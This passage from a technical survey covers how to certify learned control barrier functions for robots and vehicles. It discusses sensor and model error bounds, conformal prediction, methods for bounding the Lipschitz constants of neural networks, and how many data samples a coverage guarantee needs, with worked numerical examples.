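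Suppose a crosswind changes the car's sideways acceleration by up to w in either direction, the car can measure the wind, and h changes by s per unit of sideways speed. Between the strongest gust from the left and the strongest from the right, q changes by 2sw, so Bnd_q is 2sw. The engineer could instead let F̂ describe still air and treat the wind as a model error, which subtracts only sw. For demonstrations recorded in still air, this halves the amount subtracted. But in operation, the filter must then allow for the worst gust at every moment, even when the car measures no wind.

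### When more demonstrations cannot help

If γ_dyn = 0.05, Bnd_q = 0.01, Lip_q = 2 and Lip_Y = 1, the covering radius in measurement space must be at most (0.05 − 0.01)/2 = 0.02. The sensor error and the spacing of the data must together stay within this limit.

| Sensor error Δ_X | Largest permitted ε |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.019 | 0.001 |
| 0.02 or more | none |

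With Δ_X = 0.01, half of the radius is left for the data. At 0.02 nothing is left, and above 0.02 the inequality fails even if the demonstrations fill D. The engineer then needs a better estimator, less variation over time, or an h with a higher ratio of margin to slope.

The table understates the effect of sensor error, because q already contains a deduction for it. If Lip_B is also 2, then Δ_X = 0.01 lowers q by 0.02 at every demonstration, so B has to reach 0.07 there for q to reach 0.05. The deduction in q allows for the error in the current estimate, and the one in the table allows for the error in the recorded estimates.

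Lip_Y is an awkward constant, because Y is the map that the engineer does not know. For a camera it may also be very large, since an image with sharp edges changes a lot when the camera moves slightly. Fortunately, a more direct argument avoids Lip_Y when Δ_X is a single number and the stand-in for Lip_B does not depend on y. The estimate X̂(y) is within Δ_X of x, and x is within ε of X̂(y_i), so the two estimates are at most ε + Δ_X apart. Then q can fall by at most Lip_B(ε + Δ_X) between them, and the condition becomes

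ε + Δ_X ≤ (γ_dyn − Bnd_q)/Lip_B

with Lip_B taken over balls of radius ε + Δ_X around the recorded estimates. The sensor error still uses up part of the radius, but the only property of the camera that matters is Δ_X.

Sensor error also weakens the test of whether the current state is in D. The state is certain to be in D only if its estimate is closer than ε − Δ_X to a recorded one. In the second row of the table, ε − Δ_X is zero, so no estimate can pass the test. The guarantee for a system that starts in C does not depend on the test, but the engineer loses a way to notice that the system has left the region where the theorem applies.

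### Systems whose state can jump

*Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (Robey, Lindemann and colleagues, 2021) covers hybrid systems such as walking robots. It combines the hybrid condition of Lindemann and colleagues with two error bounds, Δ_c for the continuous motion (flow) and Δ_d for the jumps. It assumes that the controller knows the state exactly.

During flow, the deduction is ‖∇h‖Δ_c, as above. A jump error displaces the state that follows, as a sensor error displaces the estimate, so the deduction is again a Lipschitz constant times the error:

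h(predicted state after the jump) − L_h Δ_d ≥ 0

For a bouncing ball with a speed limit of 2, a suitable function is h = 4 − v². If the model predicts a rebound at speed 1.9, the predicted value of h is 0.39. The slope of h is at most 4 in magnitude up to the speed limit, so the condition tolerates an error of about 0.097 in the rebound speed.

The separate nets for flow and jumps each gain a time bound M:

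ε_c ≤ (γ_c − M_c)/L_c for the flow

ε_d ≤ (γ_d − M_d)/L_d for the jumps

A recording of one step may contain hundreds of flow states but only one footfall, so the data can be dense for flows and sparse for jumps. But the states at which a jump can occur usually form a set with one dimension fewer, which takes fewer points to cover.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-legged walker with four state variables. They trained with noise of up to 0.25 in the dynamics and tested with noise of up to 0.4. The robust function performed better under noise than one trained without error bounds. The function trained without error bounds still did much better than the expert controller that supplied the data, which they attribute to the training margins.

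### Where do the error bounds come from?

Both theorems of Lindemann and colleagues take the error bounds as given, but an engineer can sometimes calculate one. In a second test, the walker's hip mass varied between 9.25 and 10.75 while the model assumed 10. Robey and colleagues set Δ_c to 0.1 and noted that one could find it more accurately from the largest difference between the model and the true dynamics over that range. This calculation gives a real worst case if the mass stays in the range and the equations are otherwise right.

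More often the bounds come from data. In their driving simulation, Lindemann and colleagues estimated Δ_F and Δ_G from simulations and chose Δ_X from a plot of the estimator's errors on its training images. Errors elsewhere can exceed the largest error in a finite sample, just as seven passing values of q did not rule out a dip between them.

Dean and colleagues offer a more principled bound for a simple learned estimator. It finds the training measurements that resemble the current one and averages the states recorded with them. If m training states lie within a distance r of the true state, the error is at most

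Lr + σ/√m

Here L is the product of the Lipschitz constants of Y and its inverse. The first term arises because the neighbours' states differ from the true state, and the second is the noise that remains after averaging. The constant σ grows with the noise in the recorded states, the number of state variables and, slowly, the required confidence.

So Δ_X also depends on data density and a Lipschitz constant, and it can need much denser data than the net does. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, an error bound of 0.01 takes, for example, 400 training states within 0.005 of every state, whereas the net needs one demonstration within 0.01. Training the estimator also requires recorded states, while demonstrations need only measurements and inputs. If Δ_X is too large, more data can therefore still help, but only if they improve the estimator. Dean and colleagues show that these data should be densest where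 the barrier condition holds by the smallest margin.

The preprint of Lindemann and colleagues cites this work as a way to obtain Δ_X from finite data with high probability. But that probability applies to one measurement fixed in advance, while the theorem needs a bound that holds for all measurements at once. If the bound may fail with probability 0.01 at each of 100 measurements, the failure probabilities add up to 1, which leaves no combined guarantee. Dean and colleagues call the extension to a whole set "nontrivial" and refer to other work for it. Their averaging rule also jumps whenever a training point enters or leaves the neighbourhood, although the theorems assume a continuous estimator.

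Their own experiment, on a simulated Segway, used a different estimator, trained on 800 labelled camera images. With an assumed error bound of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in the safe set, but a standard filter did not. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound, so the theorem did not cover that run. The Segway stayed safe anyway, probably because the deductions allow for a worst case that rarely occurs.

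Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 obtains bounds by conformal prediction. The engineer sets aside calibration data, measures the estimator's error on each item and uses one of the largest errors as the bound. With 99 calibration errors, the next error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest. As *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states, this requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but the new data must be exchangeable with the calibration data, which roughly means that both come from the same source. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the dynamics, where the resulting bound could serve as Δ_F.

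The theorem requires a worst-case bound, and a 95% bound is much weaker. The simulated Segway's camera delivered 15 images per second, so a 5% chance of exceeding the bound on each image allows a violation every 1.3 seconds on average. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set gives a bound that fails more often. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses this problem with a version of the guarantee that holds for the particular calibration set in use.

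A single bound for all states can also be looser than necessary for some of them, because it must cover the states where the estimator is least accurate. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, let the bound vary with the state and obtained tighter safety guarantees for a simulated car climbing out of a valley. The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues can use such bounds in q, where Δ_X may depend on the measurement, but its covering radius still includes the largest Δ_X. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses a different weakness of measurement-robust filters, their assumption of a fixed error bound, by developing a controller that adapts when measurements are unlike the training data.

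## How can the Lipschitz constant of a learned function be bounded?

The conditions so far require the covering radius ε to be at most a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant L, so the proofs need an upper bound on L. The proof is invalid if the engineer's figure is too low, which the data may not reveal, while a figure that is too high keeps the proof valid but requires more data. Doubling L halves the permitted ε, and covering a region of n dimensions with balls of half the radius takes about 2ⁿ times as many balls. That is 16 times as many for the lane-keeping car's four variables and 64 for the two aircraft's six. A tight bound on L is therefore worth computing even if it takes a long time.

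### A formula for random Fourier features

The planar example used a weighted sum of ℓ cosines with frequencies w_i and weights θ_i. No cosine is steeper than its frequency allows, and from this Robey and colleagues derive

L_h ≤ √(2/ℓ) · ‖W‖ · ‖θ‖

where ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix of frequencies and ‖θ‖ is the length of the list of weights. A computer evaluates this almost instantly.

The formula can be very loose because it bounds the slope as if every cosine were at its steepest at the same state. It also gives a global constant, which covers states far from the data. In the planar example, the vector of 200 scaled cosines has a norm of at most √2, and h falls to −210 away from the data, so ‖θ‖ must be at least 148. For frequencies drawn as in the example, ‖W‖ is about 17, so the formula gives a constant of 250 or more, while the guarantee allowed at most 6. Part of this large bound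 probably reflects real steepness in h, but the steep regions need not lie in the ring where the guarantee applies.

The curvature limit M gives a tighter bound. Within a ball of radius ε, the slope can exceed the slope at the centre by at most Mε. In the planar example, this adds about 5 to the gradient at each data point, which is still a lot when the limit is 6 but far less than 250.

### The product of layer norms

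A neural network alternates between weight matrices and activation functions. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Common activation functions, such as tanh and ReLU (which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise), have slopes of at most 1. The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore at most the product of the norms of its weight matrices.

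This bound takes little computation for networks of any size, because a computer finds each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the product over many layers may be loose. The bound is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction of the previous layer's output and the activations involved are at their maximum slope.

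Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The function is zero up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The first layer copies x into two neurons and the second subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. Each layer has norm √2, so multiplying the norms gives a bound of 2. The slope could reach 2 only if the two outputs moved in opposite directions, but neither output decreases as x increases.

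The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) describes the same function. As a network, it has three weight matrices, each with norm 1, so the product bound is 1. So two networks that compute the same function can have different product bounds.

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard (*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, 2026), so no known algorithm does it in a reasonable time for every network. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either on or off, so 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, each with its own slope. Exact methods such as LipMIP, which handles ReLU networks on bounded regions, are exponential-time algorithms, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). In practice, engineers compute an upper bound instead.

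### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, developed a much tighter bound called LipSDP. It accounts for how neurons move together. Compare two inputs a distance d apart, and let a_i and b_i be the resulting changes in the i-th neuron's input and output. Because the activation's slope is between 0 and 1, b_i lies between 0 and a_i, so

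b_i(a_i − b_i) ≥ 0

LipSDP gives each of these inequalities a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 and seeks the smallest ρ for which

ρd² − |change in f|² − 2 Σ λ_i b_i(a_i − b_i)

is never negative, whatever values d and the b_i take. Since the sum is itself zero or positive, f then changes by at most √ρ · d, and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. Finding the best ρ and λ_i is a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose constraint is that a matrix has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign.

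In the small example, both neurons receive the same change, so a₁ = a₂ = d, and f changes by b₁ − b₂. With ρ = 1 and both multipliers equal to 1, the expression becomes

d² − (b₁ − b₂)² − 2b₁(d − b₁) − 2b₂(d − b₂) = (d − b₁ − b₂)²

A square is never negative, so this proves that the constant is at most 1, which is exact.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP, with one multiplier per layer, one per neuron, or additional multipliers for pairs of neurons. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows that the last version is invalid, using a cosine-shaped network whose true constant is about 1 but for which the method accepts arbitrarily small values. This matters here because Robey and colleagues point to LipSDP as the way to bound a neural h and describe it in terms of couplings between pairs of neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning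 via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids the problem by using only one multiplier per neuron.

The version of LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron took 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative available in polynomial time, but as needing far more computation than the product of norms. Newer methods need less computation. ECLipsE splits the large matrix condition into small ones and solves them layer by layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while EP-LipSDP turns the semidefinite program into an eigenvalue problem and keeps the optimal bound.

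For safety functions, LipSDP's running time is probably not the main obstacle. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verifies networks with up to 512 hidden neurons, and LipSDP takes seconds on a network of that size.

On networks that classify handwritten digits, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP's bound almost coincided with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. They treat this norm as a lower bound on the true constant, but it can exceed the true constant. It is the slope that the network would have with every neuron on, and there may be no input that turns them all on. For example, the function ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) has slopes of only 0 and 1, because one neuron is on above 1 and the other below −1, but the product of its weight matrices is 2. LipSDP also gives 2,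 since it does not use the biases, the constants that determine where each neuron turns on. The close match on the digit networks therefore shows that LipSDP could hardly have given a lower figure for those weights, though the true constants may be lower.

### Local constants

A method that uses the biases can work on one region at a time. This suits the guarantee, which needs L only within a ball around each data point. In the last example, a ball of radius less than 1 cannot contain both inputs above 1 and inputs below −1, so at most one neuron can be on inside it and the local constant is at most 1.

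Bound propagation automates this reasoning. Starting from the ball of inputs, it computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If a ReLU neuron's input stays positive throughout its range, the slope is 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is 0. For tanh, a narrower range of inputs gives a narrower range of slopes. The ranges widen from layer to layer, so the method may give no useful information on a large region. It works much better on small regions. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* adds that, for sufficiently small radii, a computer can find local constants to any accuracy in polynomial time.

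*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) may present the strongest recent method of this kind, which combines local ranges with semidefinite programming. For each layer, the method first bounds how fast each neuron's input can change with the network's input. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius gives the range of the neuron's input around its value at the centre. This range limits the activation's slope, and the slope limits are used in a small semidefinite program for that layer. The computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. A faster variant replaces the programs with a closed-form expression, which helps when thousands of data points each need their own constant.

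In experiments, the local bounds were significantly tighter than global ones. On small enough regions, they approached the size of the gradient at the centre. No valid bound can be lower than that, so these bounds could hardly be tightened further.

The paper's explicit formula for tanh can underestimate a neuron's maximum slope because it uses only the endpoints of the neuron's range. For a range from −1 to 2, it gives a maximum slope of 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at zero. This underestimate could make the resulting L too small. Implementations for tanh should instead follow the method's general rule, which takes the largest slope anywhere in the range.

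### Networks with a limited constant

The engineer can limit L in advance instead of measuring it after training. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its norm whenever the norm exceeds 1. The network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and multiplying its output by a chosen L_h changes that bound to L_h. This adds little computation to training. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* instead builds a condition like LipSDP's into training, which takes more computation but lets the network use more of the permitted slope.

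A limit on the norms of the weight matrices can keep a function's slope well below what the limit allows. To meet the limit, both matrices of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) must be divided by √2. This halves the function, so its steepest slope is only 0.5 although the limit allows 1. The three-layer version of the same function needs no division. How much the limit reduces the slope therefore depends on whether training finds weights that use the available slope.

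A limit set in advance also lets the engineer calculate the width of the buffer between safe and unsafe points before training. The limit must still be high enough for h to meet its margins, which means at least about 2.4 in the planar example.

### Why the barrier condition is harder

The barrier condition q contains the gradient of h, so bounding L_q also requires bounding L_∇, the Lipschitz constant of that gradient. The methods above bound L_h but not L_∇. In the small ReLU example, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

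Smooth activations remove the jump in the gradient, but the gradient may still change very quickly. The function ln(1 + e^(kx))/k is a smooth version of ReLU whose slope never exceeds 1 but whose curvature reaches k/4. With k = 40, the smoothed example still has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, while its gradient changes at a rate of about 10 per unit of distance.

For a network with one hidden layer, differentiating twice gives

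L_∇ ≤ c · max|v_i| · ‖W‖²

where W is the first weight matrix, the v_i are the output weights, and c is the largest second derivative of the activation, about 0.77 for tanh. A deeper network adds one such term for each hidden layer, and each term contains the squared norms of all the matrices up to that layer. If the product of those norms overstates the true stretching by a factor of 2, the term may be too large by a factor of 4.

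In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for bounding L_∇ for a network except sampling after training, which does not give a proven upper bound. Bound propagation has since been extended to gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and each matrix depends on the state through the activations' slopes. Vertovec and colleagues bound the entries of these matrices above and below by linear functions of the state, then combine these into linear upper and lower bounds on the gradient over a small region. The proof uses L_∇ only to limit how far the gradient can move from its value at a data point, and these bounds can do the same. The method works for tanh and other common activations. Vertovec and colleagues themselves use it to bound the barrier condition directly, without a Lipschitz constant for q.

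A discrete-time condition avoids the gradient because it compares h at the current state with h at the next. The covering radius in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* depends only on L_h and on a Lipschitz constant of the map from one state to the next under the chosen controller. But this approach can require much denser data. Suppose q clears a margin of 0.05 per second. Over a step of 0.01 seconds, the margin is 0.0005. If both constants are about 1, the permitted radius near the edge of the certified set is also about 0.0005. In continuous time with L_q = 2, it would be 0.025, or 50 times larger. The discrete-time radius is smaller because the argument bounds the changes in the two values of h separately, even though they nearly cancel over a short step.

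### When the dynamics are unknown

The engineer always has the network's weights but may not have the machine's equations. Without those equations, the engineer cannot compute L_F, the Lipschitz constant of the motion, or L_q, which depends on it. Estimating these constants from data, by dividing the change in q between two sampled states by the distance between them, gives only a lower bound on L, because no such ratio can exceed the true constant. The guarantee needs an upper bound.

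For the function with a dip between 3 and 4, every slope between data points is zero, although the true Lipschitz constant is 2. With L = 0, any spacing between data points would satisfy the guarantee's condition. Gradients at sampled states can also underestimate the constant, and Xu and Sivaranjani note that estimates from automatic differentiation are not strict upper bounds.

Extreme-value estimation tries to infer the true maximum from the sampled ones. Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, base their algorithm on a method that Wood and Zhang published in 1996. It has four steps:

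1. Draw many pairs of points, each pair no more than a distance δ apart.
2. Compute the slope between the two points of each pair and record the largest.
3. Repeat this for many batches of pairs, which gives a list of maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list and use its upper endpoint as the estimate of L.

Under this distribution, the probability that a batch's maximum is at most r is

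exp(−((L − r)/s)^k) for r ≤ L

where s and k describe its width and shape. The fitted endpoint L may be higher than any slope in the sample, which a plain maximum can never be.

Zaker and colleagues apply the algorithm to networks with arbitrarily many rooms or vehicles, whose equations and connections are unknown. They learn a certificate function for each room or vehicle, then estimate one Lipschitz constant for that function and another for a quantity that compares its values before and after a time step. Since the certificate functions are published as simple formulas, one can calculate the first constant exactly. One can also calculate how large the second could be before their proof fails.

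| | Rooms | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate function, estimated L | 116.2564 | 1.0050 |
| Certificate function, exact L | 116.2564 | 1.0050 |
| Change over a time step, estimated L | 55.5127 | 0.1418 |
| Change over a time step, largest L that the proof allows | about 3,006 | about 8.4 |

The estimates for the certificate functions are correct to every published digit, though these are easy cases. The estimates that depend on the unknown dynamics cannot be checked this way, but the proofs would still hold if these estimates were more than 50 times too low. These two results look quite safe. A proof with a smaller margin would depend much more on the accuracy of the estimate.

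The method's theoretical support is weaker than one would expect from the numbers. The convergence result that Zaker and colleagues cite requires δ to approach zero while the number of pairs per batch and the number of batches both grow without limit. It gives no error bound for a finite sample. They assume in a footnote that the constants are accurate, without giving a confidence level, so what they call a correctness guarantee depends on that assumption.

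The fit also assumes that the steepest slopes can be inferred from the sampled ones. If a steep strip takes up a millionth of the region, ten thousand random pairs will almost certainly miss it, and the fitted distribution will describe only the rest of the function. CLEVER, an extreme-value method for neural networks, has the same limitation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes CLEVER's estimates as often tight but not as formal certificates.

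Convergence requires ever closer pairs of points, but measurement noise makes the slope between two points less reliable as they get closer. If each measured value may be off by 0.001, the slope may be off by 0.2 for points 0.01 apart and by 2 for points 0.001 apart. Zaker and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data record each step exactly.

Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor makes an underestimate less likely, but a factor of 2 again requires about 2ⁿ times as many samples and still doesn't prove that the result is an upper bound. Physical knowledge can provide that proof. For example, at a given speed, a car's sideways motion responds most sharply when its tyres are stiff and its mass is low. The stiffest tyres that fit the car and the mass of the empty car therefore give an upper bound on L_F, provided that the form of the equations is right.

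## How is data density measured, and how many samples does a guarantee need?

Once γ and L are fixed, the engineer must show that every state in the region is within γ/L of a data point. Whether this holds depends on the widest gap in the data, which extra points elsewhere do not reduce.

Units also matter, because a car's state mixes metres, radians and metres per second. Switching from radians to degrees makes one coordinate 57 times larger, which changes both ε and L. Scaling the variables so that q changes about equally fast in every direction is usually best. Otherwise, the direction in which q changes fastest determines the spacing in all of them.

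### Grids and random points

For a grid, the covering radius follows from a formula. Divide the region into cubes of side s and put a point at the centre of each. The corners are the farthest states from the centre, at a distance of s√n/2. Setting this distance equal to ε gives

s = 2ε/√n

so a unit cube needs √n/(2ε) points along each side, rounded up, and that number to the power n in total. With ε = 0.05 and two variables, this is 15 points per side, or 225. With six variables it is 25 per side, or about 244 million. Recording that many states at ten per second would take about nine months of non-stop driving.

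Other arrangements can cover the cube with fewer points than a grid. But in any arrangement, the total volume of the balls of radius ε around the points must be at least the volume of the cube, so there must be at least 1/(v_n εⁿ) points, where v_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

Random points do somewhat worse than a grid. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, prove that for N independent uniform draws from a unit cube with n ≥ 2, the expected covering radius approaches

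(2ⁿ⁻¹/(n v_n) · ln N/N)^(1/n)

as N grows. Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks at the same rate as the best possible arrangement. The table compares the three counts for ε = 0.05. The last column applies the limiting formula to finite N, so it is approximate.

| State variables | Grid | Fewest that any arrangement could use | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 128 | 860 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 32,000 | 890,000 |
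| 6 | 244 million | 12 million | 1.4 billion |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The expected covering radius does not guarantee anything about a particular draw, but a cruder argument gives a bound that holds with high probability. Divide the cube into K equal cells whose diagonal is at most ε. If every cell contains a sample, every state is within ε of one. The probability that N draws leave some cell empty is at most Ke^(−N/K). In two dimensions K is 841, and about 9,500 draws bring this bound down to 1%. The engineer can also check the cells after the draw. If none is empty, the covering radius is certain to be at most ε.

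Fewer draws are enough if the points are drawn after h is trained. If q is negative at some state, it is below γ throughout the ball of radius γ/L around that state, so any draw that lands in the ball fails the margin. Even at a corner of a unit square, a quarter of the ball lies inside the square. For γ/L = 0.05, that quarter is about 0.2% of the square's area, and 2,350 independent draws all miss it with a probability of 1%. So if 2,350 such draws all clear the margin, the condition holds at every state in the square, with 99% confidence. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* contains a version of this argument, but it ignores the part of the ball that may lie outside the region, so its sample count can be too low for thin regions.

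### Recorded trajectories

There is no such formula for demonstrations. Recording at a higher rate puts the points closer together along each path but does not narrow the gaps between paths. The results for random points do not apply either, because consecutive states depend on each other and a good driver spends little time near the edge of the lane.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, show how much the error can grow when few samples fall near an edge. They drew starting states from a disc of radius 1, with density proportional to (1 − r)^β at distance r from the centre, let the states move for a fixed time, and estimated the set of states reached. With a million samples, one of their estimators had a mean error of 0.007 for uniform sampling (β = 0), 0.06 for β = 2 and 0.18 for β = 4. The chance that a sample lands within ε of a given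 point on the edge is proportional to ε^(β+2). For ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1 in 400 for β = 0 and 1 in 64 million for β = 4.

For trajectories, then, the engineer has to measure the covering radius over the region where the machine is supposed to operate, since the demonstrations cover D by definition. One way is to spread check points over that region so that they form a δ-net, compute the distance from each check point to the nearest data point, take the maximum and add δ. The result is a valid upper bound on the covering radius, because moving a state by δ changes its distance to the nearest data point by at most δ. The check points require only distance calculations, with no extra driving, but their number grows with the dimension just as a grid's does.

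### Finding the edge of the data

The layer labelled unsafe has its own covering radius, ε_N. The algorithm of Lindemann and colleagues picks the outermost demonstrations for this layer. It lists the k nearest neighbours of every data point, counts how many of these lists each point appears in (its number of reverse nearest neighbours), and labels a point unsafe if its count is at or below a threshold η.

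Suppose seven points lie in a row, one unit apart, and k = 2. The two end points each appear in one neighbor list and the others appear in two or three, so setting η = 1 selects only the end points.

But the count also depends on how crowded the data is around a point. An isolated demonstration in the middle of the data may be labelled unsafe because it appears in few lists, and points in a dense clump at the edge may not get that label because they appear in each other's lists. The algorithm therefore does not guarantee that the labelled points enclose the data.

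In their driving simulation, Lindemann and colleagues set k to 200 and chose η so that 40% of the safe points became boundary points. A share this large is unsurprising when the state has many dimensions, because most of a region's volume then lies near its surface. In a unit cube, the states within 0.05 of the surface make up 19% of the volume in two dimensions, 34% in four and 72% in twelve.

One suggested estimate of ε_N is "the maximum or an average" of the distances from each data point to its nearest labelled neighbour, but both can be too small. Suppose the labelled points lie on a line at 0, 0.1, 1, 1.1, 2 and 2.1. Each is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, so the maximum and the average are both 0.1. But the state at 0.55 is 0.45 from the nearest labelled point. Using 0.1 in the condition ε_N < γ_unsafe/L_h could therefore lead an engineer to accept a function up to 4.5 times too steep.

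The estimate can fail even on a perfect grid. If neighbouring grid points in n dimensions are s apart, the covering radius is s√n/2, which is larger than s when n is greater than four. Distances between data points do not measure how far other points in the region can be from the data, so the check points above have to cover the whole region.

Even an average over such check points would be wrong. If 99 of them are 0.01 from the nearest labelled point and one is 0.5 away, the average is about 0.015, but the theorem requires at least 0.5. The valid figure is again the maximum distance over a δ-net, plus δ. If it is too large, the engineer can add artificial points near the labelled ones, as Lindemann and colleagues also suggest.

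### Why the count grows exponentially

Choosing the sample points more cleverly cannot remove the exponential growth if the guarantee relies only on samples and a Lipschitz constant. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for this, based on a bump hidden between the samples. With the signs used here, the bump is a dip in q.

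Let the region be a ball of radius 1, and suppose that q equals γ everywhere except in a cone-shaped dip, where it falls with slope L towards a single point. If the dip has radius ρ, its depth is Lρ and it occupies a fraction ρⁿ of the ball's volume. When M uniform draws all clear the margin, they can rule out dips that occupy much more than 1/M of the volume, but not smaller ones. A dip of radius M^(−1/n) may therefore remain, with a depth of LM^(−1/n). To be sure that q is not negative at the bottom, this depth must be at most γ, which requires

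M ≥ (L/γ)ⁿ

up to a constant factor. For L/γ = 20, this is 400 samples in two dimensions and 64 million in six.

The argument assumes uniform draws, but Dietrich and colleagues also cite an optimisation theorem that gives the same order of growth for any method that learns about a function only by evaluating it. This includes methods that choose each new point based on earlier results. They conclude that where a sampling method is acceptable, certainty is rarely worth the samples it requires, and they recommend guarantees that allow a small probability of violation.

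Their conclusion is too pessimistic for a learned safety function with known dynamics. The engineer has the network's weights and the equations of motion, so q is not a black box, and a formal verifier can use this information to rule out dips at unsampled states. The lower bound applies when this information is missing or ignored.

### Sampled reachable sets

Liu and colleagues prove a similar limit for a different problem, which is to find all the states that a machine can reach at time T from a given set of starting states. The method draws random starting states, follows each one to time T, and estimates the reachable set from the end points. For an estimate accurate to within a distance r, the worst-case number of samples grows as

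(e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ

where L is here the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set.

The proof compares two starting sets, each formed by cutting a small hole in the same ball of radius R, but in different places. Draws from one set can distinguish it from the other only if at least one lands in the other set's hole. If the hole has radius ρ, this happens with probability (ρ/R)ⁿ per draw, so it takes about (R/ρ)ⁿ draws. The dynamics can also spread states apart by a factor of up to e^(LT), so a hole of size r at the end may have had a size of only re^(−LT) at the start.

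For the upper bound, Liu and colleagues assume that the starting set has no thin spikes and that the sampling density is nowhere far below uniform. They describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but the constants also differ by a factor of 2^(3n+1). With n = 4, L = T = R = 1, r = 0.05 and 99% confidence, the lower bound is about 1.1 million samples and the upper bound is about 65 billion. The bounds show how fast the required number of samples grows, but they are of little use for planning an experiment.

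The barrier condition avoids the factor e^(LT) because it concerns the rate of change of h at a single moment. The number of samples needed to check it therefore does not grow with operating time. This is a considerable advantage over following trajectories when the dynamics spread states apart.

Liu and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms with two, three and four links (four, six and eight state variables). From their fitted slopes, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four variables and 65 times as many with eight. A sampler that searches for unexplored end points reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. Both pairs are below the theoretical worst case of 16 and 256, perhaps partly because the convex hull used as the estimate fills gaps between samples. The lower bound covers only independent draws, so the evidence that targeted sampling also scales poorly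 with dimension is experimental.

### Fewer samples away from the edge

The counts so far use one radius for the whole region. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* lets the radius grow with h. Deep inside C, h can drop a lot in one step without the system leaving C, so the samples there can be farther apart.

Let x⁺ be the next state under the chosen controller, and suppose that every sample x_i satisfies

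h(x_i⁺) ≥ (1 − c)h(x_i) + γ

with c between 0 and 1. The aim is to prove a weaker condition at every state in C:

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − c′)h(x)

where c′ is between c and 1. This still prevents h from becoming negative. Now take a state x within ε of x_i. Compared with the sample, h(x⁺) can be lower by at most L_h L_f ε, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the map from x to x⁺. The term (1 − c′)h(x) can be higher by at most (1 − c′)L_h ε. Therefore

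h(x⁺) − (1 − c′)h(x) ≥ γ + (c′ − c)h(x_i) − L_h(L_f + 1 − c′)ε

and the right side is zero or positive if

ε ≤ (γ + (c′ − c)h_min)/(L_h(L_f + 1 − c′))

where h_min is the lowest value of h in the segment of C that the samples cover. If c′ = c, the term with h_min vanishes and the radius is the same everywhere. The saving comes entirely from proving less than the samples satisfy.

The published test has two state variables, with c = 0.2, γ = 0.01, L_h = 1.69 and L_f = 1.43. For c′ = 0.4, the formula permits a radius of about 0.0034 near the edge of C and about 0.06 where h is greatest.

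| c′ | Segments | Samples with one radius | Samples with a radius for each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 |

The reduction is between 10-fold and 19-fold. The value of L_f came from sampled pairs of states, which give only a lower bound, so the test shows the reduction but does not strictly certify the function.

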